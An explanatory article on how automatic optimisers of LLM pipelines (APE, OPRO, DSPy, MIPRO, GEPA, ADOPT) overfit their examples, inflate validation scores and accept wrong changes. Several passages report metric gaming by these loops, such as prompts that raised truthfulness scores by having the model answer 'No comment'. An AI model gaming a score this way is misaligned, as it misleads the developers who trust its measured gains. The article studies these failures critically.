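# How automatic optimisers of LLM pipelines overfit their examples and write wrong changes

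## What an optimiser of an LLM pipeline does

An LLM pipeline is a program that calls one or more large language models (LLMs) in several steps to do a job, such as answering questions from a library of documents. An optimiser is a second program that tunes the pipeline. It proposes a change, runs the changed pipeline on example cases, scores the outputs and keeps the change if the score goes up. It repeats this, often dozens of times. The optimiser edits the text and code around the task model, which is the language model that does the pipeline's work, but normally leaves the model itself unchanged.

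Developers use optimisers because tuning prompts by hand is slow, and wording that works well with one model can work badly with another. *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide from the makers of DSPy, a software library for building pipelines, describes a program for writing haiku that started with the instruction "Write a classical haiku given the provided inputs." The optimiser turned this into a long list of requirements about syllables, imagery and grammar, and the program's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%. A larger model with the original instruction scored 82.4%.

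This procedure can fit the pipeline to the example cases instead of the task. Many of the changes it proposes are also wrong, and some of those are accepted.

### A small pipeline and its editable parts

A pipeline that answers questions from an encyclopaedia might have three steps. In the retrieval step, a language model turns the question into a search query, and a search engine returns a few articles. In the answer step, a language model reads the articles and works out an answer. The format step puts the answer into the form the next program expects, such as a JSON object (a plain-text record with named fields) containing only the answer.

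Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the paper behind one of the most used optimisers, write such a system as $\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$. $M$ is the list of language-model steps, each with its own prompt, $C$ is the control flow that decides which step runs when, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the input and output formats. A case is a pair $(x, m)$: an input $x$, and whatever the scorer needs to judge the output, such as the right answer. The metric $\mu$ returns a number between 0 and 1. With the model weights fixed, the optimiser looks for the set of prompts $\Pi$ that solves

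$$\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mu\left(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m\right)\right]$$

within a limited number of runs. $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the whole range of cases that the pipeline may meet. No optimiser can compute that average. It has to make do with the average over a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and overfitting lives in the difference between the two.

In the encyclopaedia pipeline, an optimiser could edit:

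- the instructions, for instance by telling the retrieval step not to repeat the question word for word;
- the worked examples, meaning solved cases that the prompt shows to the task model before the new one;
- the number and order of steps, for instance by adding a second search after the first;
- the code, for instance by replacing the language model in the format step with a few lines that build the JSON object.

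Of these parts, worked examples tend to overfit and instructions tend to generalise, according to DSPy's *Optimizers*, because a set of examples describes the particular cases it came from, while an instruction can state a general pattern across them. The guide presents this as a default that may not always hold. Early optimisers searched for a single better instruction, but the newest may rewrite the entire program.

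### The loop

Optimisers differ in their details, but most follow roughly the sequence that Agrawal and colleagues set out for GEPA:

1. The optimiser picks a version of the pipeline to improve (at the start there is only the original) and runs it on a handful of training examples.
2. It records a score for each case, along with a trace: the search query, the articles that came back, the reasoning in the answer step, the final output. Some scorers add a line of text about what was wrong.
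3. The proposer, a language model or coding agent, receives the current instruction with these traces and scores, and writes a rewrite, that is, one proposed change.
4. The optimiser runs the changed pipeline on the same handful of cases.
5. If the score has not improved, the optimiser discards the rewrite. If it has, the new version joins the pool of candidates and the optimiser scores it on a separate validation set.
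6. When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

In the version of GEPA that ships with DSPy, the proposer receives only three cases per rewrite by default, and cases with a perfect score are removed first, as DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains. Removing them is sensible, because a proposer that reads successes might change behaviour that already works. But its input then doesn't show which parts of the old instruction those successes depended on.

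Most changes that proposers write are not improvements, at least in the runs where someone has checked every attempt. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on up to 600 cases not used in the search. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace. The loop therefore relies on scoring to reject most proposals.

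Some optimisers take more care in proposing changes. In *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent runs the loop, one helper traces each failure to a step of the pipeline, and another reviews every proposed change before it runs. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) uses a simpler loop, in which a language model writes prompts from randomly drawn training examples, without reading any failures, and the prompt with the best validation score is kept. Over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini as the task model, this matched GEPA's average accuracy with 55% fewer runs, although GEPA did better on some reasoning-heavy tasks. The comparison used only one random seed, but it suggests that a good part of an optimiser's gain comes from trying many prompts and picking one, so the method of picking matters.

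### Three sets of cases

Choosing fairly among candidates requires three sets of cases. The proposer may read the inputs and scores of the training examples. The optimiser uses the validation set to choose among candidates, and in a clean design the proposer never reads it. The held-out test set plays no part in proposing or choosing candidates, and the developer scores only the final pipeline on it, once. Kassianik and colleagues enforce this division by letting their coding agent open individual training cases but giving it only aggregate scores for the other two sets.

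DSPy advises developers that 30 examples can be useful but 300 is a better target, with 20% for training and 80% for validation. Developers of neural networks usually use most of their data for training. The larger validation share makes sense here because a proposer can write an instruction from three cases, but telling two similar candidates apart takes many.

If training and validation share cases, a rewrite that copies the answer to a training question into the prompt gets full marks for that question when the optimiser chooses a winner. This can happen by accident in DSPy, where GEPA validates on the training set if the user doesn't supply a validation set. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of language models that check AI-written clinical notes for omissions, warns against splitting data row by row, which can cause a less visible overlap. Two test pairs from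 one consultation share a transcript, so if one goes into training and the other into validation, the transcript appears in both.

A developer who reports the winner's validation score as the result is using the validation set as a test set, and that score tends to be too high because the winner was chosen partly by luck. Suppose four candidates would each answer half of all possible cases correctly. On 16 validation cases, each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. The highest of four independent scores is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 13 points better than it is. With 256 cases, the overestimate is about 3 points. This effect is called selection inflation, or the winner's curse. It is smaller for real candidates, because they resemble one another and answer the same cases, but it grows with a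 longer search.

Hu and Tang measured it in GEPA, with 16 validation cases and 600 held-out ones:

| Task | Gain on the validation set (points) | Gain on held-out cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation cases, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. This discrepancy does not affect the gains reported in the original GEPA paper, which were measured on separate test sets. The larger validation set made the measured gain more accurate but did not give a much better prompt. In longer runs on TREC, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 cases and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set gives noisier scores but needs fewer evaluations per candidate, so on the same budget GEPA gathered 91 candidates with it and 9 with the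 larger set.

Test cases can also leak into the search. When Chen reran StablePrompt, an optimiser based on reinforcement learning, the code for one benchmark had to be fixed because its training and test sets shared cases. StablePrompt's protocol also takes the five prompts with the best training scores and reports the one that does best on the test set. Chen kept this rule to compare methods on equal terms, but says it makes the absolute scores optimistic.

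A smaller gain on the test set does not by itself prove overfitting. Kassianik and colleagues tuned prompts for sorting software vulnerabilities into categories. GPT-5 gained 7.0 points on the 173 development cases and 4.0 on the 827 test cases, which looks like the usual drop, but a small security model tuned the same way gained 4.1 points on the development cases and 7.1 on the test cases. Scores on sets of this size are noisy, and the rarest categories in this benchmark appear only in the test set.

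### Overfitting and erroneous rewrites

Overfitting is a gain on the cases used for tuning that does not carry over to new cases of the same task. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an object-counting task to illustrate how overfitting gets into a prompt. A broad rule would tell the task model to list every item before giving the total, which helps with any counting question. A narrow rule reads, "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits." Such a rule can arise when a training case asks how many vegetables are on a shopping list, the task model leaves out the tomatoes, and the proposer adds a rule to fix that one mistake. The training score goes up, but on a list of chairs and lamps the rule only makes the prompt longer.

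An erroneous rewrite is a change that is wrong in itself. It may be based on a misreading of why a case failed, drop or contradict an instruction that the pipeline needs, break the code or the output format, or change what the pipeline computes. These errors often involve answer formats, because scorers can be very literal. A common scorer for GSM8K takes the last number in the response as the answer. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) shows a response that contained the correct answer, 91, in a sentence that also mentioned 10. The scorer took 10 as the answer and marked the response wrong. The optimiser helped by adding a line that told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end. If a later rewrite deleted that line to tidy the prompt, correct answers would start to score zero on both training and new cases, even though the model's arithmetic was as good as before.

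The tomato rule is true but overfits, while deleting the line was a mistake that didn't involve overfitting. A single rewrite can also have both faults. Suppose the task model had counted the tomatoes correctly but skipped a carrot, and the proposer wrongly blamed the tomatoes and wrote a rule about them. If the task model happened to catch the carrot on the next run, the optimiser would credit the new rule and keep it. The change would be based on a misdiagnosis, and its apparent gain would be limited to that one case.

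A held-out test catches overfitting but can miss a wrong change. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three optimisers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from several articles. The starting prompt told the model to output a JSON object and nothing else. On new cases, accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, so there was little or no overfitting. But the tuned prompts also led the model to reason in plain text before the JSON, although nearly all of them still contained the instruction against it. Han and Kim had capped responses at 200 tokens (word fragments), and between 14% and 47% of responses hit the cap before giving an answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, every response contained an answer and accuracy rose to between 55% and 64%. The added reasoning does no harm if the cap is high enough and the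 program that reads the output can skip it, but a program that expects only JSON fails on every such response. With the original prompt, the model usually broke the instruction too, by putting a code fence around the JSON, but a parser can strip that off.

Companies deploy tuned pipelines because of the reported gain. According to DSPy, Shopify moved one task from GPT-5 to a small tuned model that was about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable, and Dropbox doubled a program's accuracy while moving to a smaller model. A single optimisation run can cost hundreds of dollars, so it is cheaper to tune once and reuse the saved prompt, but any fault in that prompt then repeats with every request. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) points out that an answer copied into a prompt keeps scoring well until the person or company it names changes, and recommends rescoring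 deployed prompts on a schedule against fresh cases about other entities. The problem appeared sooner in the study of clinical notes, where the first tuning campaign saved a new prompt after a gain of five to seven points, which can occur by chance with 20 validation consultations. On unseen consultations, that prompt raised false alarms at a rate of 21.9%.

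## Searching for one better instruction, 2022 to 2023

The first optimisers of this kind searched for a single instruction and changed nothing else in the program. Many earlier methods for tuning prompts needed access to a model's internals, such as its gradients, which companies that sell access through an API usually do not provide. From 2022, researchers had a language model write candidate instructions and scored them using only the task model's answers.

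### APE: guessing the instruction from solved cases

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a language model five input-output pairs and has it guess the instruction that produced them. From "cat, cats" and "box, boxes" it might guess "Write the plural of the word." APE collects 50 guesses by default, runs them on training examples and keeps the one with the most correct answers. To reduce model calls, it can test all the candidates on a few examples first, then test only the promising ones on more. On 24 simple language tasks, the winning instructions did at least as well as human-written ones.

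Zhou and colleagues also tried a loop in which the model rephrased the best instructions and APE scored the new versions. The candidates stopped improving after about three rounds, and the best final instruction was rarely much better than the one found without the loop, so they left it off by default.

Their evidence on overfitting was encouraging. They had a model propose 200 instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and scored the instructions on 100 of the questions. The ten best also did well on the other 717. The instructions were all general, and none contained a question from the set. But some raised the truthfulness score by getting the model to answer "No comment", which counts as truthful but tells the user nothing. A held-out test can't reveal this, because "No comment" also counts as truthful on new questions. Zhou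 and colleagues noticed it because they also scored how informative the answers were.

Zhou and colleagues suspected overfitting in one place. APE had chosen its instructions by testing them without worked examples, and adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on three of the 24 tasks. The researchers guessed that the instructions had been fitted too closely to prompts without examples.

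### OPRO: showing the proposer its earlier scores

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) improved the loop by showing the proposer what had already been tried. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), gives the proposer the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their training scores, along with three training examples. The proposer then writes a new instruction intended to score higher. OPRO samples eight new instructions per step, scores them and updates the list, so a full run of 200 steps tries up to 1,600 instructions.

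On GSM8K, OPRO scored candidate instructions on about 260 training problems. Google's PaLM 2-L, the task model, solved 60.8% of the test problems with the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test score for each pair of models, which slightly inflates the result. This selection explains little of the 19-point gain, because chance typically moves a score by only about one point on 1,319 test problems. The "deep breath" instruction also beat hand-written ones on two other sets of mathematics problems.

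Yang and colleagues did not use a validation set by default. They argued that overfitting does little harm if all candidates overfit to a similar extent. If every instruction scores ten points too high on the training examples, the best one still comes first. They tested this in two experiments by splitting the cases into equal training, validation and test sets and measuring validation accuracy every three steps, and found that it rose and fell with training accuracy. The accuracy curves are averages over three runs, so they show that the search as a whole made progress, but they can't show that the top-scoring instruction was really better than the next few.

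The gaps themselves were not small. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. OPRO tuned on at most 50 cases per task and tested on the rest. With PaLM 2-L, the per-task figures average out to a gain over an empty prompt of 27 points on the training examples and 18 on the test cases. So about two thirds of the gain carried over, but this varied greatly by task:

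| Task | Gain on training examples (points) | Gain on test cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 42.0 | 24.0 |
| Judging what caused an event | 55.1 | 8.7 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 18.0 | −7.0 |

In the shuffled-objects task, people swap things such as balls or books, and the model has to work out who ends up with what. The instruction that OPRO found begins "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball". It was placed at the start of PaLM 2-L's answer, so the model began each new case with facts from a different case. Compared with an empty prompt, the instruction raised training accuracy from 14.0% to 32.0% but lowered test accuracy from 23.5% to 16.5%. Chance may explain part of that fall, but this is the harmful kind of overfitting, because the instruction that scored higher in training scored lower on the test.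 The proposals were also poor, since "Let's think step by step" scored 58.0% on the same training examples and 61.5% on the test cases. OPRO would have ranked it higher if the proposer had written it.

It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether an instruction overfits. For the counting task with text-bison, another Google model, one OPRO run produced "Determine the total count of mentioned vegetables accurately", although many of the cases are about other things. The instruction looks as narrow as the rule about tomatoes, but accuracy rose by 18 points on the training examples and 14 on the test cases, presumably because the model took it as a general request to count.

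Yang and colleagues also tried showing the proposer failed cases instead of random ones, with similar results. They concluded that the proposer could not identify what had gone wrong from the failures alone. ProTeGi, another optimiser from 2023, tackled this problem with written feedback.

### Evolutionary search

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a population of prompts. In one version, a language model combines two parent prompts into a new one and then alters it, and the highest-scoring prompts survive to the next round. The model sees only prompts, so it has no training examples to copy, but it also has little information about the task. When Yang and colleagues started EvoPrompt from two generic instructions on GSM8K, its results got worse.

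Guo and colleagues chose the winning instruction on a development set and reported its score on a test set. For BIG-Bench Hard, however, they drew the development cases from the test set. Their better variant gained an average of 3.5 points on this benchmark. If the final scores included those development cases, part of that gain came from cases the search had already used.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved both task prompts and the instructions for altering them. Its search repeatedly compares two members of a population of 50 and replaces the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the better one. Each prompt is scored on 100 cases drawn at random from the whole training set, whereas OPRO reuses one small subset throughout. Random draws make it harder for a prompt to survive by suiting particular cases, but they add noise to the scores. For a prompt with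 80% accuracy, the standard deviation is four percentage points.

Promptbreeder's best prompt for GSM8K without worked examples was the word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9% with PaLM 2-L. A one-word prompt is too short to contain any information about the training problems.

### A bound on the gap

Statistical theory can turn this point about length into a guarantee. Suppose a developer writes down $N$ prompts before looking at any cases, and then scores them all on $n$ cases drawn independently from the task. For one prompt, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of the $N$ prompts is off by that much is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this total equal to a failure probability $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that,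 with probability at least $1-d$, every prompt satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}.$$

Trying more prompts raises the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. With 100 cases and $d = 0.05$, it is 21 points for 200 prompts and 24 points for 2,000.

A search like OPRO breaks the condition that the prompts are chosen before the cases, because it writes later instructions after seeing how earlier ones scored. To keep the guarantee, $N$ has to count every prompt the search could have written. For 50 tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln N = 50 \times \ln 50{,}000 \approx 541$. With 100 examples, the bound is then 165 points, which is uninformative because two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points. Lowering the bound to 10 points would take about 27,000 examples.

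But nearly all of those 50-token strings are gibberish that no proposer would write. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, took advantage of this by weighting each prompt $p$ by $P(p)$, the probability that a language model would produce it. In its simplest form, the bound becomes

$$\text{gap}(p) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(p)) + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}.$$

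Each prompt gets a share of the failure probability $d$ in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to at most one, so the total stays within $d$. The bound is tighter for likely prompts than for gibberish. If the language model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of about 1 in 20, then 50 tokens contribute 150 instead of 541, and the bound drops from 165 points to 88. This bound is still weak, and a useful guarantee needs a shorter prompt or more examples.

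Akinwande and colleagues tested a close variant of this formula on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to a short text for each class. Their search built the texts one token at a time, each time adding the token that gave the highest training accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes:

| Training images | Training error | Test error | Unweighted bound on test error | Weighted bound on test error |
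|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 167.5% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | 180.1% | 63.7% |

With all the images, the prompts barely overfit and the weighted bound was fairly close to the real error. Akinwande and colleagues also gave some of the training images random labels. Training accuracy fell together with test accuracy, so the search could not find short texts that reproduced the noise, although large neural networks can memorise random labels. The researchers concluded from results like these that prompt engineering does not seem to overfit. With 20 images per class, however, the gap was 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, and people who tune LLM pipelines usually have small training sets. The bounds also assume that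 CLIP's training data did not include these images, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check.

### A worked case with few examples

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get a useful bound from a few hundred examples. They gave the language model a sentence about the task, in this case detecting hate speech, before it assigned a probability $P$ to a prompt. This made sensible prompts much more likely. For "Does this input contain hate speech?", $\ln(1/P)$ fell from 39.6 to 26.9.

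Their search, which used the bound itself as its target, settled on "Is this hate speech?", with $\ln(1/P) = 17.4$ and a training error of 13.1%. Take 160 examples, roughly the number they used, and $d = 0.1$. The simple formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{17.4 + 3.0}{320}} \approx 0.25,$$

so the true error should be at most about 38%. If all strings of five tokens counted equally, the limit would be 55%. Madras and colleagues use a different inequality and report a bound of 46.8%. The measured test error was 11.2%, so even the tighter figure is more than three times too high. They say themselves that the bound may not be low enough to be useful.

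They also ran the search to maximise training accuracy alone. It found a much longer question, which lists characteristics such as race and religion and asks about the intent to cause harm. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its test error was higher, at 14.1%. Its $\ln(1/P)$ was 83.3, for which the simple formula allows a gap of 52 points. The theory would predict this pattern, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

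### Where the argument weakens

The theory gives a useful guarantee for short, plausible prompts, but the guarantee weakens quickly as prompts grow. With 100 examples and ordinary English in which each token has a probability of 1 in 20, the bound on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new examples passes 100 points at about 65 tokens. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 150,000 examples. A useless bound does not mean that a prompt overfits, and OPRO's typical gaps were much smaller than the theory could have guaranteed from 50 examples. But a long prompt, unlike one of a few words, has room for the answers to particular training cases.

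The same mathematics applies to code, since code is also text. If the original program was fixed before the search, only the edit needs to be likely, so a one-line repair incurs only a small penalty. But the optimisers of 2026 write hundreds of lines of harness code, and the penalties for thousands of tokens add up even if each token is easy to predict. Code can also store exact answers in a table and look them up without error, whereas a task model may not use an answer written into its prompt.

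Held-out cases avoid the problem of length. If a developer finishes a prompt or program before scoring it on fresh cases, $N$ is 1 regardless of the text's length. With 200 fresh cases, the measured accuracy is within 10 points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. OPRO's default omits this check during the search, when it could still affect which instruction is chosen. Repeated choices on the same validation set also weaken the check, through selection inflation.

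All of these guarantees apply only if new cases come from the same source as the scored ones and the task model stays the same. One of APE's best-known instructions starts "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Zhou and colleagues found that it scored 43.0% on GSM8K with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, compared with 40.7% for the older "Let's think step by step". When Yang and colleagues ran both on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, APE's instruction scored 58.8% and the older one 71.8%.

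## Tuning every step of a pipeline at once, 2023 to 2024

APE, OPRO and the evolutionary methods tuned one instruction for one model call. A pipeline makes several calls, and developers usually have correct answers only for the last one. For example, they may know the answer to each training question but not the best search queries for finding it. In 2023, optimisers in the DSPy library began to tune every step using only a score for the final output.

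### How DSPy collects worked examples

In *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), the developer declares what each step takes in and produces, but doesn't write its prompt. For example, "context, question -> search_query" declares a step that reads some articles and a question and writes a search query. A module is a step that carries out such a declaration by building a prompt, calling the language model and reading the output. The developer also supplies training inputs and a metric for the final output, such as an exact match with the right answer.

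The simplest optimiser, BootstrapFewShot, fills the prompts with worked examples that the pipeline itself has produced. It runs the pipeline on a training question and records every module's input and output. If the final answer passes the metric, each recorded pair becomes a worked example in that module's prompt. Otherwise, the optimiser discards the run. *Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (2022), DSPy's forerunner, already filled in missing intermediate steps this way. A second optimiser builds many random sets of these examples and keeps the set with the best validation score.

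On GSM8K, a single call to GPT-3.5 with no examples solved 25.2% of the test problems. After two rounds of collecting examples, the same program solved 61.7%. Khattab and colleagues looked at the new prompts and found that the examples included the calculation in the answer field. The program had no separate field for reasoning, and the metric checked only the final number, so these responses passed and the optimiser copied them into the prompt. The gain is real, but a program that expects only a number in the answer field would now receive the calculation as well.

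### One run of MIPRO

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which searches over instructions and worked examples together. One of their pipelines answers HotpotQA questions with two modules. The first writes search queries and runs twice, and the second writes the answer. With Llama 3 8B as the task model and 500 training questions, a run goes as follows:

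1. MIPRO runs the original pipeline on training questions and keeps the runs with right answers. From these it builds 30 sets of worked examples for each module.
2. The proposer, GPT-3.5, writes 30 instructions for each module. It reads a summary of the training data, a summary of the pipeline's code, some successful examples and a tip, such as to describe a high-stakes scenario. It doesn't read failed runs.
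3. MIPRO picks one instruction and one set of examples for each module. There are 30⁴, or 810,000, possible combinations, so it relies on a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts which combinations will score well. The surrogate favours options that have appeared more often in good trials than in bad ones.
4. MIPRO runs the chosen combination on a small random batch of training questions and updates the surrogate with the score.
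5. At regular intervals, it takes the combination with the best average batch score and runs it on all 500 training questions.
6. After about 300 batches, it returns the combination with the highest score on the full training set.

This procedure raised the average test score on all seven tasks that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried:

| Task | Training cases | Gain in training (points) | Gain on test cases (points) |
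|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 500 | 13.6 | 10.3 |
| HotpotQA with extra format rules | 500 | 14.6 | 17.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 500 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negations) | 500 | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| Iris (identifying flowers from measurements) | 75 | 52.0 | 47.7 |
| Iris with a misspelt prompt | 75 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 120 | 51.9 | 47.4 |

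On the four tasks with 500 training cases, the average gain was 15.1 points in training and 12.9 on the test, a much smaller drop than OPRO's with 50 cases. The very large gain on heart disease is weak evidence of better medical judgement. The original program scored 26.8% on a yes-or-no question, far below what guessing would score, so it was probably giving many answers in a form the metric didn't accept.

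The results on Iris hint at overfitting. Worked examples alone scored 95.2% in training and 94.1% on the test. When MIPRO tuned the instructions as well, the training score rose to 98.4% but the test score fell to 88.6%. The test set had only 75 flowers, so the fall amounts to about four flowers and could be chance.

Worked examples did not clearly overfit more than instructions, despite the rule of thumb in DSPy's guide. On ScoNe, examples alone gained 17.9 points in training and 6.3 on the test, while the instructions that scored best in training gained 13.0 and 7.0. On HotpotQA, instructions lost the larger share of their gain. They gained 6.5 points in training and 2.9 on the test, while examples gained 13.2 and 9.7. Examples gave the higher test score on most tasks. The exception was a version of HotpotQA with extra rules, such as writing people's names in lower case and ending dates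 with "Peace!". A few examples can't cover every rule, and on this version examples alone scored 10.4%, instructions alone 14.6% and both together 23.3%.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A pipeline can reach the right final answer even when an earlier step went wrong. For example, one HotpotQA question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. If the search query retrieves articles about neither, the answer step can still guess correctly half the time. BootstrapFewShot would then copy the useless query into the prompt as an example of a good one. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) reports cases in which wrong intermediate outputs became worked examples because the final answer was correct.

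A small calculation shows how common they could be. Suppose the query is good in 60% of runs. The answer is right in 80% of runs with a good query and 20% of runs with a bad one, because the model sometimes remembers the fact or guesses it. The share of bad queries among the runs that pass is then

$$\frac{0.4\times0.2}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx 14\%.$$

The filter helps, since 40% of all queries were bad, but a prompt with eight worked examples still has a 71% chance of containing at least one bad one.

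Singhvi and colleagues added checks on the intermediate steps. In their question-answering pipeline, a search query had to be shorter than 100 characters and different from earlier queries. If a query failed, the pipeline tried again, with the failed query and an error message in the prompt. On 500 test questions, GPT-3.5 answered 41.6% correctly without examples, 40.4% with ordinary collected examples and 46.2% with examples collected under the checks. Chance could just about explain the difference between the last two scores. The checked examples also sometimes showed a mistake and its correction, so the gain may not come from the filtering alone. A query could also pass both checks and still be a search for the wrong information.

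Copied examples can also spread a fault that barely shows in the overall score. In another of their tasks, the pipeline wrote tweets that answered a question. Ordinary examples raised the overall quality score from 30.5% to 32.8%, but the share of tweets rated engaging fell from 32.2% to 2.0%. With examples collected under the checks, 73.0% of tweets were rated engaging.

### Working out which step failed

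A pipeline that gives a wrong answer scores zero whether the search, the reasoning or the formatting failed. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is called credit assignment. Without it, a bad instruction can be kept because the other steps do well. In one MIPRO run on HoVer, a trial gave one query-writing step an instruction about a particular sports stadium and one summarising step an instruction about a Spanish-language radio station, each evidently drawn from a single example. The pipeline still scored 32.4%, compared with 30.2% for the original.

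Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found instructions like these even in some of the best programs. On ScoNe, the best instruction from one run described a detective and a suspect wearing gloves, although the task covers all kinds of negation puzzles. They suggested that better credit assignment might be needed to remove such instructions, or that the instructions might help by acting as worked examples, but they did not settle which.

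Changing one step at a time would make it easier to identify which step affected the result, but it takes many runs, and a better query may not help until the answer step can use the extra articles. MIPRO's surrogate can learn from combinations, but it only chooses among existing instructions and can't guide the proposer in writing new ones.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ADOPT*, try to work out separate feedback for each step. One of their cases asks where the game Angry Birds first launched. The right answer is New Zealand, but the pipeline answered "iOS and Maemo devices". ADOPT handles such a failure in several stages:

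1. A language model studies successful runs and describes what each step contributes to the final answer.
2. It compares the wrong answer with the right one and explains what went wrong in the pipeline as a whole. Here the pipeline had taken "where" to mean a type of device.
3. Using the description from the first stage, it works out what the query step should have done differently, and writes a corrected output: "In which country was the Angry Birds game first released".
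4. ADOPT collects corrected outputs from several failures, and an ordinary single-prompt optimiser uses them as training examples for that step.
5. A search tries combinations of the new prompts on the whole pipeline and keeps the best.

The final prompt for the query step mentions neither Angry Birds nor New Zealand, so ADOPT did not simply memorise this case. But the procedure doesn't run a corrected query to check whether it finds the right article. A wrong diagnosis can therefore become a training example, and only the search in the last stage can stop it from doing harm.

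ADOPT also chooses which steps get more new prompts in the next round. It estimates each step's Shapley value, which is the average gain from updating that step over all possible orders of updating the steps. Suppose a two-step pipeline scores 50% with the old prompts, 56% with only a new query prompt, 52% with only a new answer prompt and 62% with both. The new query prompt adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so the query step's value is 8. The answer step's value is 4, so the query step gets more new prompts.

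With Qwen2.5-72B as the task model, Zhao and colleagues report these test accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Original pipeline | MIPRO | GEPA | ADOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52% | 62% | 63% | 69% |
| HoVer | 55% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Emergency triage | 71% | 78% | 83% | 89% |
| Detecting harmful content | 58% | 67% | 71% | 75% |

Removing the step-by-step diagnosis lowered accuracy to 64% on HotpotQA and 67% on HoVer. Removing the search over combinations lowered it slightly more, to 62% and 66%. Prompts that look better for their own step don't always work well together, and sometimes the old prompt is the better choice. Removing the Shapley values hardly changed accuracy but increased token use by about half.

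These figures may be somewhat too high. In the experiments that remove parts of the method, Zhao and colleagues report the best accuracy over ten rounds, and they state that all their metrics come from the test set. The full method has the same figures in those experiments as in the main comparison. If they are the best of ten test scores, part of ADOPT's lead over GEPA could be luck, depending on whether GEPA's scores were chosen the same way.

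FAPO, by Kassianik and colleagues, takes a more direct approach. Its failure-tracing helper reads each step's recorded output and separates failures that a prompt edit could fix from those that need a change to the pipeline's structure.

### The size of selection inflation

Selection inflation affects all of these optimisers, and its size depends on the number of candidates and of validation cases. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each of which would answer 70% of all possible cases correctly, and the optimiser scores each on 50 cases. The standard error of one score, meaning its typical chance deviation, is

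$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}}\approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the expected best score of $K$ candidates with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ cases is

$$p+\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard normal curve. For 20 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.87, so the winner should score about 82%. It is no better than the others, and on new cases it would get 70%. With 500 cases, the standard error is 2.0 points and the excess falls to about 4 points.

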